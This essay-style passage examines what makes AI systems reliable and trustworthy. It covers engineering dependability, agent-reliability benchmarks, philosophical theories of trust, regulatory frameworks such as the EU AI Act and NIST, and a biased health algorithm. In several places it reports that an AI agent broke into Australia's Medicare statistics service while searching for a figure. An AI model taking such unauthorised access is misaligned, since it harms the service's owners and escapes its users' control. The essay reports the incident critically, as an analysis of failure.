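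Fault removal falls partly on each side. Testers learn something about the reader when they find the mistake about centimetres, but programmers then change the reader to correct it. The earlier test results now describe an old version, so Avižienis and colleagues want engineers to repeat the checks after every correction. They also group prevention with removal, which aim at systems without faults, and tolerance with forecasting, which help people live with systems that have some.

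Engineers can reach only limited confidence that a system will work as intended. Nobody can fully check whether a test's assumptions match the conditions of real use. For some attributes there is no accepted way to calculate a probability, and the specification testers work from is likely to contain faults. Assessors therefore often look at how carefully a company developed a system as well as how the system performs.

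### Accepted dependence and trusted components

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. System A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's, and A trusts B if A, or someone acting for A, judges that amount of dependence acceptable. A "system" can include people and organisations. The judgement may be written into a contract, but it may also be unthinking, or even unwilling if A has no alternative.

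They add that one can measure A's trust in B by how far A lacks the means to tolerate B's failures. Suppose a hospital where two radiologists read every scan adds an AI as a third check. If the AI misses a tumour, one of the radiologists will probably find it, so by this measure the hospital places little trust in the AI, however enthusiastic the staff may be. If the hospital later dismisses one radiologist and tells the other to look only at scans the AI flags, it trusts the AI a great deal, even if all the staff have doubts.

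Many philosophers would hesitate to call unwilling dependence trust. A radiologist whose manager orders them to use the reader seems only to rely on it. Still, the definition is practical because an engineer can find out where a hospital places its trust by looking at how the work is organised, without interviewing anyone.

Security engineers similarly call a component trusted if its failure can break the security of the system, and trustworthy if it will not fail. Suppose a hospital has one server that checks everybody's password. An attacker who takes over the server can open every patient's file, so the server is trusted whatever anyone thinks of it. A better server would be more trustworthy but no less trusted. Because every trusted component is a risk, careful designers try to have few of them and to keep them simple enough for people to examine.

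The AI agent that broke into Medicare's statistics service was trusted but not trustworthy. Apart from the service's own defences, only the model's behaviour could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could make the model more trustworthy by training it to behave better. It could also make the model less trusted by cutting off its internet access, which would work even if the training did not.

### How consistently AI models answer simple questions

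Researchers usually report how often an AI model succeeds on a test when it tries each question once. To measure consistency, they let the model try each question several times. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and pass^4 is the chance that all four do. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%. Pass@4 suits tasks in which a right answer is easy to recognise, such as finding a proof that a computer can check, while pass^4 suits tasks in which people will act on whatever answer they get.

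*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied such measures to 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of the five, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

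Much of a drop like this comes from multiplying probabilities. If four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 89%. The stricter score mainly reflects the effect of the same 3% error rate on someone who needs every answer to be right.

The 85.8% score also doesn't estimate how consistently the best models handle easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text. Users should therefore expect worse than average results when a model reads pictures and better ones when it reads text.

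### How reliably agents carry out tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's success rate leaves out much of what safety engineers care about. They measure whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, copes with changed conditions, gives warning when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does fail. They tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random.

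They measure consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, so the score does not measure reliability in the engineering sense, which would be zero for that agent. The score is still useful alongside a success rate, because users can learn to avoid a task on which an agent always fails.

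Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, and consistency of outcome remained low for every model. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did worse after a harmless change of wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Recent models express confidence that better matches their actual success, and the most recent ones break fewer rules. The study includes models only up to mid-2026, so it does not cover those released in the autumn.

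Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also point out that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

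Agents increasingly work through long chains of steps. The obvious first estimate of their success rate is pⁿ, where p is the success rate on a single step and n is the number of steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this estimate on chains of up to 20 tasks, each of which requires the agent to use other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately, so it would pass 35% of 20-task chains if failures were independent. It actually passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result. The rest may reflect real competence, such as recovering from a mistake.

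There is also evidence that one error makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult tasks could explain this by causing both the first failure and the later ones. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sinha and others that is harder to explain this way. Sinha's team inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work, and the model's later accuracy fell even though they had supplied the knowledge and the plan it needed.

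*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. An average success rate describes such an agent poorly, because a typical run either goes well or fails badly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that weak recovery makes the chance of an error-free run fall faster than a constant failure rate would imply. As stated, this can't be right, because what an agent does after its first error doesn't affect whether it makes one. The argument works better for errors that aren't failures themselves but make a later failure more likely.

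Wang and colleagues model that case. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers from errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that an agent can gain a lot from noticing its mistakes, even if it makes as many as before.

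Wang and colleagues also used a Claude model to analyse 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31%, something flagged a problem, but no response removed it. Because the study covers only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents correct a mistake and go on to succeed. Returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been a sufficient remedy in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

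## Philosophers on whether a machine can be trustworthy

Most philosophers of trust think that trustworthiness is reliability plus something else, so showing that a scan reader dependably does what its stakeholders need would not settle whether it is trustworthy. "Reliability" here means loosely that people can count on a thing, not an engineer's probability of working without failure. Ryan (2020) illustrates this view in *In AI We Trust* with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If the women know this, they can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but they would hardly call him trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about what he lacks, and the answer affects whether a machine could have it.

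### Goodwill

Annette Baier's influential answer, from 1986, is that the employer in Potter's example lacks goodwill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baier uses goodwill to explain the difference between disappointment and betrayal. In her view, betrayal is the fitting response to someone we relied on to act out of goodwill rather than selfishness or indifferent habit. The women in Potter's example never counted on their employer's goodwill. If he started to mistreat them, he would wrong them but not betray their trust, because they had not placed any in him.

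Critics reply that trust does not always involve goodwill. People trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers care about them. Relying on goodwill is also not enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness to get her money, but he does not trust her. Karen Jones once widened "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, which helps explain trust in strangers. She later gave up this approach, partly because she worried that so broad a term would cover any good motive. These disputes make little difference to machines, because a scan reader has no motives and so cannot be trustworthy as long as trustworthiness requires some motive.

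### Commitments

Katherine Hawley defines trust and trustworthiness without reference to motive. In her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it. Someone is trustworthy if they act in line with their commitments, for whatever reason. The commitments can be unspoken or unwelcome, or can come with a job. Suppose a man has come to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night, although she has never committed herself to it and would not want to. If she stops, he has no grounds for feeling betrayed, because she was reliable but had no commitment that he could trust her to meet.

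On this account, a person can be trustworthy either by keeping commitments or by avoiding commitments they would break. Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample. A sailor was struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they obeyed it. He had therefore trusted them to break a commitment. Hawley's defenders could say that the rescuers had a weightier commitment to save whoever was in most danger, but "commitment" would then come close to meaning whatever people ought to do.

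Machines do not make promises, but a defender of Hawley's account could treat their design as a commitment. A cancer detector would be committed to finding tumours because its designers built it to find them. Simion and Kelp, who proposed their own account in 2023, see two problems with this. If the designers left common tumours out of the plan, the detector would have no commitment to find them, and it could miss them all and still be perfectly trustworthy. A machine could also become trustworthy by having no commitments. A self-driving car that rejected every destination would break no commitments, so it would count as more trustworthy than a car that accepted every trip and nearly always arrived.

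In the case of people, Hawley answers the problem of missing commitments by arguing that taking on a role can commit someone to taking on further commitments. A doctor who never committed to looking for common tumours, for example, should have made that commitment. A machine might similarly have commitments because it is a cancer detector. But if a machine's commitments come from design plans, this would require a design plan for cancer detectors in general. Nobody has written one, because companies design particular products.

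### The case for speaking only of reliance

If trustworthiness requires a motive or a real commitment, then people can arguably rely on machines but cannot properly trust them. Ryan argues for this view by comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means weighing the evidence and predicting that they will do something. Baier's affective account requires goodwill from the trustee. The normative account adds an expectation about what the trustee ought to do, which makes sense only if the trustee can be responsible for failing.

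All three accounts require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, to believe the trustee is competent and to be vulnerable to what the trustee does. A radiologist can meet these conditions with a machine that reads scans. The affective and normative accounts also require that the trustee could betray the trustor. A machine cannot do this, because it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it and nobody can sensibly blame it. Only the rational account could apply to machines, and Ryan holds that it describes reliance rather than trust, because it implies that even the sexist employer's staff could trust him.

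One of Ryan's examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not go through a red light. Tavani would feel let down but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program did not let it do anything else. Ryan concludes that any trust in the robot was misplaced from the start.

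Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. On this view, applying either word to a machine is what philosophers call a category mistake, like calling a thermometer honest or dishonest. Metzinger adds that an untrustworthy company with good, robust AI would only become better at behaving unethically.

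Ryan's main practical concern is responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car made its own decision. Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning system does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that companies answer for the products they put on the market, and that it would be good if this made them more cautious. On this view, the AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service was unreliable but did not betray anyone. If any trust was betrayed, it was trust in OpenAI.

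Ryan is right that companies should not be able to shift blame onto their products, but this does not depend on what the word "trustworthy" means. People can call a bridge trustworthy and still sue the builder when it collapses. The conceptual argument also has a weak step, the claim that the rational account does not describe trust at all. Ryan supports it with cases in which people trust without good evidence of reliability, such as a peace treaty with an enemy who has broken earlier ones. But these cases do not show that someone who accepts a risk because she has good evidence is doing something other than trusting. Philosophers who treat trust as risk assessment would say that she is trusting.

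### Obligations that come from functions

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, sets out an account that aims to distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability without requiring a human psychology. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A thing is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if its disposition to meet its obligations to do that task is as strong as possible. The closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is.

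People also call things trustworthy without naming a task or a degree. On Simion and Kelp's account, such a statement is true if the thing comes close enough to maximum trustworthiness on the tasks that matter in the conversation. A radiologist who calls a scan reader trustworthy may mean that it finds tumours well, while a hospital manager may also mean that it produces reports on time. How close it must come to the maximum also depends on the context.

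Simion and Kelp derive a machine's obligations from its functions. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood, and one that stops is malfunctioning, even though hearts have no sense of duty. Carter thinks critics should grant this much. Otherwise they would have to reject either the claim that AI systems have functions or the claim that functions set standards for the things that have them, and both seem hard to deny.

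An artefact can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its maker intended it to do, so even an invention that has never worked has one. Its etiological function is what earlier things of the same type did that benefited people and helps explain why the type still exists. Cutting is a knife's design function because its maker intended it to cut, and it is also the knife's etiological function because people benefited from cutting things with earlier knives and so kept making them.

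A thing's design function and etiological function usually agree. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function generally overrides the design function when the two conflict. They argue that a functional thing's most important feature is that it reliably fulfils its function, and that designs tend to follow success. If somebody discovers a better way to cut, later knives will use it. This explains well why designs improve, but it does not quite show that a design has no authority when it conflicts with history. Cases in which the design is plainly wrong support their view better.

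Suppose a vendor designs a cancer detector to crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. If it crashes as designed, it fulfils its design function perfectly. But hospitals kept using earlier detectors because they found tumours, including common ones, so this detector has an etiological obligation to find them too. Because it fails to meet that obligation, it is less trustworthy than a rival that finds them. This conclusion is correct, but it would not follow from an account that based a machine's commitments on its design alone.

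Avižienis and colleagues would also call this a failure, since they compare the service with the function. Simion and Kelp add that when the stakeholders disagree or have overlooked something, the function comes from what earlier products of the same type did that kept people using them.

### A recommender that keeps people watching

Success can also keep a harmful product in existence. Carter's main example is the system that recommends videos on YouTube. Its goal is to keep people watching, which earns advertising revenue, and it has contributed to the spread of conspiracy theories. If the system continues to exist because it keeps people watching, then keeping them watching is its etiological function. On Simion and Kelp's account, the better it performs this function, the more trustworthy it is, whatever people watch. Carter considers this implication unacceptable.

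Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only representational functions, which are functions of getting facts right. A cancer detector would have one, and so would FaceNet, a system that identifies faces. The recommender would no longer qualify as trustworthy, but neither would most other AI. Carter's example is AlphaCode, a system from Google DeepMind that writes programs. It succeeds by producing useful code, not by representing the world accurately. It doesn't seem to belong in the same class as a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories, but the restricted account gives no way to distinguish them.

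Carter also describes ChatGPT as optimised for conversational fluency, even when this makes it less accurate. That judgement was about an early version of ChatGPT, and the contrast between AlphaCode and the recommender is enough to support the dilemma without it.

Representational and practical functions are harder to separate than the dilemma implies. Carter says that cancer detectors have a purely representational function because developers train them to classify images accurately. But hospitals keep a detector because it helps doctors treat patients, and they would soon stop using one that recognised every tumour but reported its findings in a form no doctor could use. The detector therefore also has a practical function, and considering only representational functions would leave out part of what makes it useful.

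The recommender is harder to dismiss. Simion and Kelp's best reply may be to specify who has to benefit. The knife's history involves benefits to its users, whereas the recommender may persist more because it benefits YouTube. If only benefits to users create functions, the recommender's function might be to help people find videos they are glad to have watched, and leading them to conspiracy theories would often be a failure. This gives a better verdict, but it relies on a rule about whose benefit counts, which the history alone doesn't supply. Hospitals may keep a scan reader both because it finds tumours and because it saves the manager money, and the history doesn't determine which matters more when the two conflict.

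### Systems without a history

An etiological function depends on the past success of earlier things of the same type, so the account has difficulty with anything new. Suppose a company builds the first program that predicts heart attacks from recordings of people's voices. To save money, it designs the program to report "low risk" for every woman. No earlier program of this type exists, so there is no past success from which an obligation to women could arise. The program has only its design function, which it fulfils, so it would count as trustworthy, although it is as badly designed as the detector that crashes on common tumours.

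Simion and Kelp could reply that the program belongs to a broader type, medical tests, which have long helped patients of both sexes. That seems sensible, but the program also belongs to the type of cheap health apps, which may have mostly entertained people. Somebody has to choose which type counts, and that choice largely determines the program's obligations. General-purpose AI agents raise a similar difficulty, since they perform many tasks that no earlier software performed.

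A long history can also give less guidance than it seems to. CAD, the older software for mammograms, remained in wide use although later studies found that it did not improve radiologists' readings. If it never improved them, improvement cannot explain why CAD survived, so improving readings is not its etiological function. Simion and Kelp can still fault CAD, but only by appealing to its makers' intention that it improve readings, and they rank such intentions below history.

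An alternative is to derive a system's obligations from the role it plays in a social practice and the norms that ought to govern that role. Medicine already has norms for diagnostic tests, and they apply to a new test from its first day. The program that ignores women would violate them immediately. The recommender could also fall short of the norms for whoever guides people to information, even if it was very profitable. But people have to work out what the norms ought to be, which is hardest when a new system changes the practice it joins. Still, for new systems this approach looks more promising than waiting for a history to accumulate.

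*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), another reply to Simion and Kelp, holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy conduct by the other agents involved. On this view, a program that reads scans could stop being trustworthy because its vendor started hiding bad test results, even if the program stayed the same. This fits Ryan's concern about responsibility, but it makes the word "trustworthy" less useful to a radiologist who wants to know whether the program or the vendor is at fault, since the remedies differ.

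### Stated commitments and retrained systems

Another approach takes a system's commitments from what people have explicitly required of it. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Andrea Ferrario builds on the idea that trustworthiness is the capability to uphold stated commitments, or contracts, such as keeping accuracy above 90%. Ferrario calls a system's full set of contracts its trustworthiness profile and uses it to determine when a retrained system is still the same system.

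The question arises because developers regularly retrain AI systems on new data as conditions change. Every retraining would create a new system if a system had to keep all its parts to remain the same, whereas almost no change would matter if it only had to keep its general function. Ferrario draws on a theory by Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artefacts partly by their operational principle, the rules by which the parts work together to achieve the artefact's purpose. An aeroplane and a rocket both fly, for example, but on different principles. AI systems with the same function don't share a single operational principle, so Ferrario uses the trustworthiness profile instead.

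On Ferrario's criterion, a system at one time is the same as a system at another time if and only if three conditions hold:

- They have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial data.
- They have the same trustworthiness profile.
- They have the same level of trustworthiness.

Designers calculate the level from how well the system meets its contracts. In Ferrario's simplest example, the only contract is to keep accuracy above 90%. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 otherwise. A scan reader whose accuracy slipped from 94% to 92% would stay at level 1 and remain the same system. If its accuracy fell to 85%, its level would drop to 0.5 and the original system would no longer exist.

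The same test applies to two systems at one time. Ferrario imagines two hospitals that buy copies of a program for detecting small bone fractures. One retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data. The other retrains rarely, on poor data, and its copy falls behind. By Ferrario's criterion the copies have become different systems, although they have the same name and vendor. This result is useful because a surgeon at the second hospital would learn little about her copy from a good trial of the first hospital's copy.

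More strangely, two parcel-sorting machines with different models and parts count as identical if their functions, profiles and levels match. Ferrario jokes that the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept, since the machines do not cost the same to maintain. Their objection is reasonable, because the machines are still two separate objects. The criterion makes more sense as a test of whether one machine can replace the other for a given purpose.

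Ferrario's formula also seems to conflict with one of the examples. A bug in a fitness app gives some users worse workout plans, and the app's level of trustworthiness falls. Engineers replace the model, keep the same contracts and restore the original level. Ferrario concludes that the old app did not persist, so the company has some justification for selling the repaired one as new. But the formula compares only the two end points, where the function, profile and level are all the same, so it implies that the repaired app is the old app.

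One way to remove the conflict is to require that the level stay the same throughout the period. This fits Ferrario's remark that the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two times. A scan reader that had one bad week would then become a new system. Ferrario would avoid most such cases by defining the levels broadly enough that small dips do not count. Where a dip does count, Ferrario compares the system to a watch that becomes a different watch when someone takes it apart and reassembles it, even though the parts are the same.

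What the contracts specify matters more than this puzzle to a regulator deciding whether an old approval still applies. Suppose a scan reader's only contract is to flag at least 95% of tumours. Before retraining, it flags 860 of 900 common tumours and 90 of 100 rare ones, or 95.0% in all. Afterwards, it flags 891 of the common ones and 60 of the rare ones, or 95.1%. It is still the same system under Ferrario's criterion, but it is now four times as likely to miss a rare tumour. If the contracts covered rare tumours separately, the criterion would reflect the change.

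Bad design is a problem for this approach too. If the contract for a cancer detector excludes common tumours, a detector that misses all of them still fulfils it. Ferrario can reply that contracts should express the demands of the society that uses the system as well as the designers' wishes. But whoever writes down those demands can still leave some out.

### Keeping the word or doing without it

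Some philosophers accept that machines lack goodwill and moral obligations but still want to call some of them trustworthy. They propose two concepts of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require reliability and an ethical element, and both offer some assurance to a person who is vulnerable. For people the ethical element may be goodwill or obligation, and for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. On their view, calling an AI trustworthy is not a category mistake, because it doesn't attribute human feelings to the AI.

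They argue that a separate concept is needed because reliability leaves out things that people care about. One of their examples is software for detecting skin cancer that works much less well on dark skin. This example is weaker than it looks, because reliability is relative to stated conditions, and software that misses many cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Human oversight is a better example. A program could be highly accurate for every group of patients and still leave doctors unable to question or overrule it. Doctors might reasonably object to this for reasons that a measure of accuracy does not capture.

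It is less clear why this broader concept should apply to AI but not to lifts or aircraft engines, since people are vulnerable to those too. The philosophers who propose it answer that AI systems act more autonomously and are harder to understand. That is a difference of degree, and it hardly applies to a simple program that scores credit applications with a short formula. But the concept does not need a sharp boundary if its purpose is to gather the ethical requirements for a technology under one name.

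Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, take the opposite position. They agree with Ryan that current AI cannot be morally trustworthy, because it cannot do the right thing for the right reasons, but add that moral trustworthiness would not help even if engineers could build it. Their test case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of data points to score allegations of child mistreatment. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate, using the score as one piece of information.

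A screener needs to know when the tool's score is wrong. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the tool with a perfectly moral person. A person can be perfectly moral without knowing which facts predict neglect, so the replacement would not help the screener tell good scores from bad ones. Giving the tool emotions would not help either. If it reported that fear had led it to score a case 15 out of 20, she would still have to find out what it was afraid of.

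A second figure, showing how confident the tool is in its score, would help people judge how far to rely on that score. A score of 18 out of 20 warrants more reliance if the tool is 80% confident in it than if it is 20% confident. Dorsch and Deroy also want the tool to explain its scores, for instance by showing how the result would change if a parent had no recent drug charges. They cite experiments in which confidence figures helped people decide when to rely on an AI.

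However, they describe the F1 score as a measure of a system's confidence in a prediction, when it actually summarises performance over a whole set of cases. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the system flags. A scan-reading system that flags 95 of 100 tumours and raises 300 false alarms has a precision of 24%, a recall of 95% and an F1 score of about 0.38. Because that score is the same for every scan, a radiologist cannot use it to decide which flags to doubt. She needs a probability for each scan that matches how often the system is right.

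Dorsch and Deroy do see a purpose for moral trust between people when there is no evidence of how reliable someone is at a particular task. For example, someone might let their partner cut their hair, although the partner has never cut hair before, because the partner is a good person who will take care. Dorsch and Deroy hold that this lack of evidence need not arise for the AI they discuss, because its developers train it on data with known right answers and can measure its performance. They add that using a system for something outside its training would be bad engineering.

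This is reasonable for a screening tool or a scan reader, but people routinely give general-purpose agents tasks that nobody has tested them on. The agent that broke into the Medicare service had been looking for a spending figure, and nobody could have predicted from a record of finding such figures what it would do when it could not find one. Something that worked like a conscience would be valuable in such an agent, even if the agent felt nothing. Engineers could still study it as a kind of reliability, by measuring how often the agent stays within legal and ethical limits across many unfamiliar tasks. The example therefore shows that reliability at the assigned task is not enough, though it does not show that machines can be morally trustworthy.

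To prevent confusion, Dorsch and Deroy suggest that people should speak of trustworthiness only when they mean something more than reliability. Engineers have a reason to keep calling a system trustworthy when it functions as intended, even though this rule may seem to forbid it. They need a word for a system that does what people need and nothing harmful, and "reliable" would be misleading because it already has a narrower meaning in engineering. The infusion pump with no upper dose limit, for example, could be extremely reliable and still unsafe.

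### What depends on the answer

The dispute affects how people should respond when a system fails. If Ryan and Metzinger are right, a patient whose tumour the scan-reading software missed can be disappointed in the software, but only the vendor, the hospital or the radiologist could have betrayed her. If Simion and Kelp are right, the software itself failed to meet an obligation, though not the kind that makes it blameworthy. Neither view excuses the vendor. Simion and Kelp's view also lets critics object that a vendor's product is untrustworthy because its specification is bad, even if it does exactly what the vendor designed it to do.

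The dispute also makes it less clear what "trustworthy" means when a brochure applies it to a reader. The word does not identify which specification the reader is meant to meet, and it may mean that the reader is accurate, that it treats patients fairly, or that the vendor will act in the patients' interests. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Whether the word "trustworthy" can apply to a machine makes no difference to how many tumours an AI scan reader misses. Baier and Hawley also require a trustworthy person to be competent, and philosophers who would reserve the word for humans still want machines to be reliable. A radiologist therefore needs the same evidence of how the AI performs on their own patients before looking less closely at the scans it does not flag, whether they agree with Ryan or with Simion and Kelp.

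## What ethical frameworks require beyond working as intended

Governments and standards bodies usually want "trustworthy AI" to do more than work as intended. They also want it to treat people fairly and protect their privacy, and they want somebody to be held responsible when it goes wrong. Their frameworks still include working as intended, but they vary considerably in how much importance they give it.

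### Four frameworks

The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, say that a trustworthy system must be lawful, ethical and robust. The group turned this definition into seven requirements, which cover human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, openness about how the system works, fair treatment, the effects on society and the environment, and accountability. Working as intended falls under technical robustness and safety, which is one of the seven. A scan reader that flags 97% of tumours would do well on that requirement, but it would do badly on privacy if the vendor kept patients' scans and used them in other products without permission. The definition does not include verifiability, although accountability includes auditability, meaning that assessors can examine the system.

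NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Like the EU guidelines, the framework is voluntary and lists seven characteristics, but NIST treats one of them, "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition and the base for the others. Good privacy protection cannot make up for a scan reader that misses half the tumours. The framework requires evidence indirectly, through a definition of validation taken from an international standard. That definition requires objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Read strictly, this means a good scan reader is not valid until somebody has tested it.

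A 2020 technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholder expectations "in a verifiable manner". Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues quote this definition in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*. Under it, trustworthiness consists entirely of verifiably meeting expectations, which can include privacy and fairness as well as accuracy. ISO also counts anyone a decision affects as a stakeholder, including a patient, whereas Holloway's definition excludes her unless she has authority over the design.

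A system is "verifiable" if somebody could check it, even if nobody has. A good but untested scan reader can therefore be trustworthy in ISO's sense, because a hospital could run a trial. A scan reader whose vendor forbids all outside testing arguably is not, even if it finds every tumour. Both would be trustworthy in the basic engineering sense.

Bisconti and colleagues instead define trustworthiness as an attribute that results from meeting stakeholders' expectations. This drops the requirement of verifiability and makes trustworthiness something that observers assign. They base the change on a note in the ISO report that describes trustworthiness as an attribute, but engineers also call a bridge's weight an attribute, and weight does not depend on the observer. In one of their examples, a robot pours water with awkward movements. People watching will probably doubt that it can fill the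 glass, so they will attribute little trustworthiness to it. That is a plausible account of how people come to trust robots, but buyers still need a term for whether the robot actually fills the glass.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only law among the four. *Keep Trusting* describes the 2019 guidelines as the inspiration for the Commission's original proposal. The Act's first article lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as an aim, but no article defines "trustworthy". The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, so working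 as intended is one duty among several. The Act has no definition of trustworthiness that could include verifiability, but companies must document a high-risk system and assess it against the requirements before they sell it.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor that advertises a system for finding tumours in children could not later claim that the system was intended only for adults.

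The Act's requirements are general, so much depends on the technical standards that two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing. A company that follows the finished standards can presume that it complies with the law. Bisconti and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC treat trustworthiness as an overarching framework covering characteristics such as robustness, accuracy and transparency. But experts have not agreed on a list of these characteristics or what each one means. "Transparency", for example, might require a company to tell people what its system is for, or to build one whose workings they can follow. The standards fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

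### When the intended function is the problem

A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still be harmful. For example, the AI Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If an employer uses such software to find out which staff are secretly unhappy, the intrusion gets worse as the software gets more accurate.

The employees would have the same reason to object to this kind of software if it were legal. An engineer could argue that the desired behaviour includes compliance with the law, so the software lacks Intent wherever it is illegal. But the ban took effect only in February 2025. Before then, in a country with no other law against it, the software could have met a specification that satisfied everyone with authority over it.

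### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

A system can also be unfair without anyone intending it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, describes the best-known example. American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. It gave each patient a risk score, and the programme automatically identified those in the top 3% for enrolment. The algorithm did not use race, and its score in effect predicted how much the patient's care would cost.

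Obermeyer's team compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm predicted cost equally well for both. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic identification, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. An algorithm that predicts cost will therefore rank Black patients as healthier than they are.

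To see how much this mattered, the team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting cost made some sense because sick people generally cost more to treat, insurers already have detailed spending records, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

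For an engineer, the fault lies in the specification. The algorithm was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it was trained to predict spending. It predicted spending well, so it had Correctness, but it lacked Intent. The remedy is to train on a better target. When Obermeyer's team trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model.

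This diagnosis assumes that the buyers wanted to find the patients in greatest need. If an insurer had only wanted to find its most expensive patients, the specification would have recorded its aim correctly, and the engineer would have no fault to report unless the law prohibited the result. An ethicist would still object that one of two equally sick patients had a lower chance of getting help because people like her had received less care in the past. The ethicist could also ask whether future spending should ever decide who gets help, a question that changing the training target would not answer.

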